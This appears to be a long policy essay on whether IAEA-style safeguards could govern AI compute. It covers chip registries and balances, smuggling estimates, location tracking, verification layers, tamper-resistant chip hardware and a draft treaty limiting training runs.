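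Hatz describes a 2022 study by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had undermined the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord expects that key ideas would leak from an AI project even if its security were equally strict, so rivals would stay close behind. Chip controls therefore can't guarantee much of a delay without good security for model weights and research, which a chip registry does not provide.

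The blog post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* points out that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. A regulator can check that the uranium goes into power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so a regulator has to look at what their users are doing to detect misuse.

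The post's author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to identify only excessively risky computing while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The author still thinks some export controls and customer checks are justified, but fears that whoever ran a severe worldwide regime could use it to hold on to power permanently.

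Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that because ordinary computers are poor substitutes for AI chips, the rules could leave them alone. The largest successful training run spread across different places had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. The piece cites an estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

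That is a good answer to anyone worried about inspectors searching their laptop, but a much weaker one for a drug company or climate laboratory that rents thousands of AI chips. Shavit's scheme would either monitor or exempt these users.

The objection that AI companies are privately owned seems weaker. Critics contrast them with the early nuclear programmes, which governments controlled, but nuclear safeguards already rely on accounts kept by each plant's operator. Belfield thinks rules for leading models could focus on five to ten companies, and a basic chip registry could start with reports from only six: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

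Companies can, however, stop governments from agreeing to inspections. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, which AI developers also have.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted an international authority with power over any project above some level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their models. They added that tracking compute and energy use could help and companies could start voluntarily.

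The UN Secretary-General and the Pope also backed an international body that year, but Belfield found little detail in the early proposals and tried to add some. His International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear energy. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to join, because its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. Members would begin with a chip registry, then add random audits and security features on the chips, and only later cut off states that stayed outside.

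UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed the call at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, but asked for something looser. He urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

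The next day he asked the UN Security Council for common baselines for leading AI systems and common methods of verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them. That comparison is with safety regulation, and states could set up everything he asked for without counting chips.

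Critics have attacked the IAEA model since 2023, and Hatz summarises two critiques. Stewart (2023) objected that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private organisations do much of the work. Boudreaux and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2025, made a political argument based on the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to hand control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

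Belfield's chip agreement is vulnerable to this argument. The United States and its allies control the chip supply, and Belfield thinks his agency would most likely consist of US allies without China. He acknowledges that excluded states could call the arrangement unfair and that China might see it as hostile. He responds that American export controls already deny China the best chips, and his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to them.

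Nuclear safeguards also do not bind all states equally. Comprehensive safeguards cover states that have renounced nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including the United States and China, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they volunteer. The leading AI developers are in those two countries, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement would have binding inspections in most other states but only voluntary ones in the two it most needed to check.

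The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent because they limited two rivals that already had the weapons. Each side accepted the same kinds of obligations and checked the other directly, without an international agency. The Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other monitoring from outside. The two sides first accepted extensive inspections of each other's missile sites in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

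A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are computing. The 1987 treaty was also easier to verify than an AI treaty would be, because it banned a whole class of missiles. Any such missile that remained after the deadline for destroying them was a violation. An AI treaty would allow the chips but restrict some of their uses. Hickey (2024), whose study Hatz reviewed, therefore recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart before anyone tries to verify a treaty.

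The US government currently shows little interest in such a treaty. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

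Hatz accepts most of the differences critics list but thinks they draw the wrong conclusion. She reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found that many don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others use failures like the Baruch Plan as warnings, or cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered international control before. It is also useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, if it would.

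This is a good defence of studying the IAEA but only weakly supports copying it. Hatz also selected works written to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it is not surprising that they contain some.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the agency's tools individually. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible for AI, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating. She gives a low rating to the AI version of a physical inventory, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. The part of safeguards closest to material accountancy is therefore among the hardest to carry over, and in her assessment the main obstacle is the lack of such a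 body, not the difficulty of counting hardware.

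## Whether chips can be tracked and their use verified

An AI inspectorate would have to know who holds the world's AI chips and what those chips have been computing. States could start tracking who holds the chips with existing methods, as long as chip owners cooperate. Verifying what the chips have computed depends mostly on devices and software that still need years of research.

### A balance for chips

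With a chip registry of the kind that Sastry and colleagues propose, inspectors could close a balance for each data centre, as they do for a nuclear plant:

**Missing chips = opening count + chips received − chips shipped − chips destroyed − closing count**

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships 5,000 and destroys 1,000. Inspectors should find 64,000. If they find 63,990, the operator can't blame measurement error for the difference. Ten chips are missing, and inspectors can identify them by serial number.

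The balance covers only declared chips, so it would miss chips sold before the registry began and chips from an unreported production line. Iraq's secret enrichment plants were missing from the IAEA's accounts for the same reason.

Even a small undeclared share of the world's chips could train a very large model. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1% of them is 200,000 chips. Each can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in a training run. In 90 days the 200,000 chips would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the threshold in California's SB 53.

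The same arithmetic gives a rough counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, or 0.16% of the stock.

### How many chips exist, and how many are hidden

Nobody has a ledger of the world's AI chips, so the best figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

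In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI based this figure on financial reports and analysts' estimates (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). By May the total was around 20 million, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It must be well above that now, since Broadcom alone shipped another 2 million in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's count.

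These totals are not precise enough for an inspector. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from a catch-all category, which had inflated the total by about 1 million. That 5% error is five times the 200,000 chips in the example above. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips in the world, much as inspectors estimate the amount of plutonium in a solution, because they can't count them individually like fuel assemblies.

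A registry could improve on this quickly because a few companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. Most of the difficulty would be in covering the other 29%, which is spread over many smaller owners, and any chips that nobody reports.

Smuggling can leave a large share of chips unreported. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval), in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that much of the trade goes undetected.

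The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records can be used to compare shipments with receipts, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. If both countries recorded serial numbers, customs officers could ask about particular machines.

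If the median is right, about 4% of the world's AI computing power had gone missing in this way by the end of 2025. That happened without a registry, so it is poor evidence that a registry would fail. But it suggests that 1% is an optimistic guess for how much an inspectorate would have to find in its first year.

### Knowing the customer

A state that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. Every chip would then stay in its declared rack, and the accounts would still balance. Sellers and cloud providers would therefore also have to check who their customers are, as banks already do under "know your customer" rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version for computing in which providers verify a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose.

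Each provider could do this with little new technology, but a customer refused by one provider can go to another, or rent a little from each of ten. Ansari reports a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That works across providers only if somebody combines the totals. Some bank customers split up payments in the same way, and banks report suspicious payments to a national office that can combine the reports.

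The United States has now made part of this compulsory. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. That is about 760 H100s, which could perform around 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres networked to work as one.

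The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers who had already passed background checks now face additional compliance requirements (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

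### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to have some way of detecting diversion, such as inspections of the buyer's site, statements by the company, or signals from the chip itself. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that the defence bill will also include two other bills, one of which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

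The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits. Rehman acknowledges not being a lawyer, but the objection is sound. Shavit's sampling scheme also fails if the owner can predict which chips inspectors will check.

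Chipmakers have disagreed about whether remote checks are possible. In March 2026, their trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could of course do such checks.

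Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's account. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each has the computing power of two or three H100s, that is only 1% to 1.5% of a world stock equivalent to 20 million H100s.

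EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence combines reports from the server with communication delays to locate chips. The delay limits how far away a chip can be because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the server sent its request, the chip is at most 150 km away. Using several servers in known places can narrow down the chip's location further.

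Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai, but not to distinguish between two neighbouring data centres or show who is using the chip. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's newer chips, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a location. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

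All of these measures let the United States find out where American chips have gone, but none gives China a way to check an American data centre. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty could reuse the technology, but only if China trusted location reports from an American company's software.

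### Six ways to check use

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest plan for this, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only uses that need thousands of AI chips for several months.

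Their plan divides the problem much as the IAEA does, into checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the developer produced its models and outputs in the way it claimed, and that these meet the rules' requirements, such as passing a safety test. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors must account for everything the known data centres did and show that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

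Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features inside the chip | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but a state might defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, but some versions could fit existing chips |
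| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors compare this with the declared work | Needs research and a computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

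The three layers that rely on people are the most ready. If each had an even chance of exposing a secret project, and they failed independently, at least one would expose it seven times out of eight. But they may not fail independently, because a small team of loyal staff could keep quiet, lie in interviews and give spies little to find. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how well these layers would work, and they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

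The sensor layer comes closest to material accountancy. Inspectors would work out how much computing a data centre's chips could have done, subtract the declared work they had verified, and check that the remainder is too small for a forbidden run. They would verify the declared work by rerunning parts of it on the trusted cluster, as Shavit proposed.

Accounting for what chips did resembles material accountancy at a reprocessing plant, because both are subject to measurement error. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s declares that they spent 90 days on permitted work at 40% of peak speed. If the chips really ran at 45%, they could have finished that work in 80 days and spent the other ten on something else. In ten days they could perform about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Inspectors would therefore need to know how efficiently a given job can run, which Baker and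 colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest a simpler method for data centres that only run finished models. Inspectors could limit how much data flows in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Training one model across many groups requires them to constantly exchange updates to the weights, while answering users' questions takes little data. The limit would therefore severely slow training without blocking ordinary use, and inspectors would not need to see any code. This follows Hickey's advice to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. The method would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication between groups, which they are trying to do for commercial reasons.

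Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that access can often replace technology. If chips cannot yet prove their location, inspectors can visit, count them and install cameras. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart surveyed need years of research, but they conclude that, given great political will, states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice.

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud providers' billing records are usable today. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who are trying to disguise their work. A meter on the chip that counts operations still needs basic development. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers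 them the weakest option against someone trying to cheat.

### A processor as a seal

For chips, the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's seals and cameras is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, monitors the instructions and data going in and out. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or limit which other chips the chip can connect to. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device disables itself.

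A seal has a much easier task, because it only has to show whether anyone opened a container that should have stayed shut. An AI chip is meant to run all day, so the second processor has to keep up with it and distinguish permitted from forbidden work. That takes complicated software, which may contain mistakes.

It is also harder for rivals to trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on FlexHEGs commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, worry that a state could plant a subtle weakness in the design. They suggest that all sides review an open design or develop one together. If that fails, each device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the added cost from about 5% to 10%.

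Somebody could also tamper with the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take apart about one finished device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 63%. If 10,000 were compromised, the sample would almost certainly include one, but if only 100 were, the chance would be less than 10%. Sampling therefore protects well against secret training, which takes thousands of chips, but poorly against theft of a model's weights, for which one compromised device might be enough.

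Unlike a seal, which can't shut down a reactor, a FlexHEG could stop a chip from working. That makes it useful for enforcement, but also alarming to anyone who depends on the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

Ansari argues that governments should require only that tampering with this hardware leaves evidence, as the IAEA does for its seals. This standard is much lower, but it requires inspectors to keep visiting. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. For metering built into the chip, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough chips have it.

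The chips already in use may matter less than this delay suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, today's chips would make up a ninth of the total after two years. But they could still train today's models, so a registry would have to cover them too.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that combines most of these methods. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until they can do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Several models already on the market were trained with more compute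 than the upper limit allows, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

States would first find the existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data and their intelligence agencies. They could also demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to inspect any site in another member state at short notice, but no member used it in the first 25 years. Challenge inspections would be a weak basis for finding hidden chips if states were as reluctant to request them.

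The coalition would then move the chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside those facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days.

Such a low limit requires a very accurate count. About 320 H100s, or one chip in every 62,000 in a stock of 20 million, could complete a banned run in 90 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is about 2,000 times the number needed for such a run. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that depends on finding hidden chips far more reliably than anyone has so far.

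The draft treaty would also restrict some AI research, on the expectation that better algorithms will make small training runs more dangerous over time. Inspectors can't count research as they count chips, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for this part.
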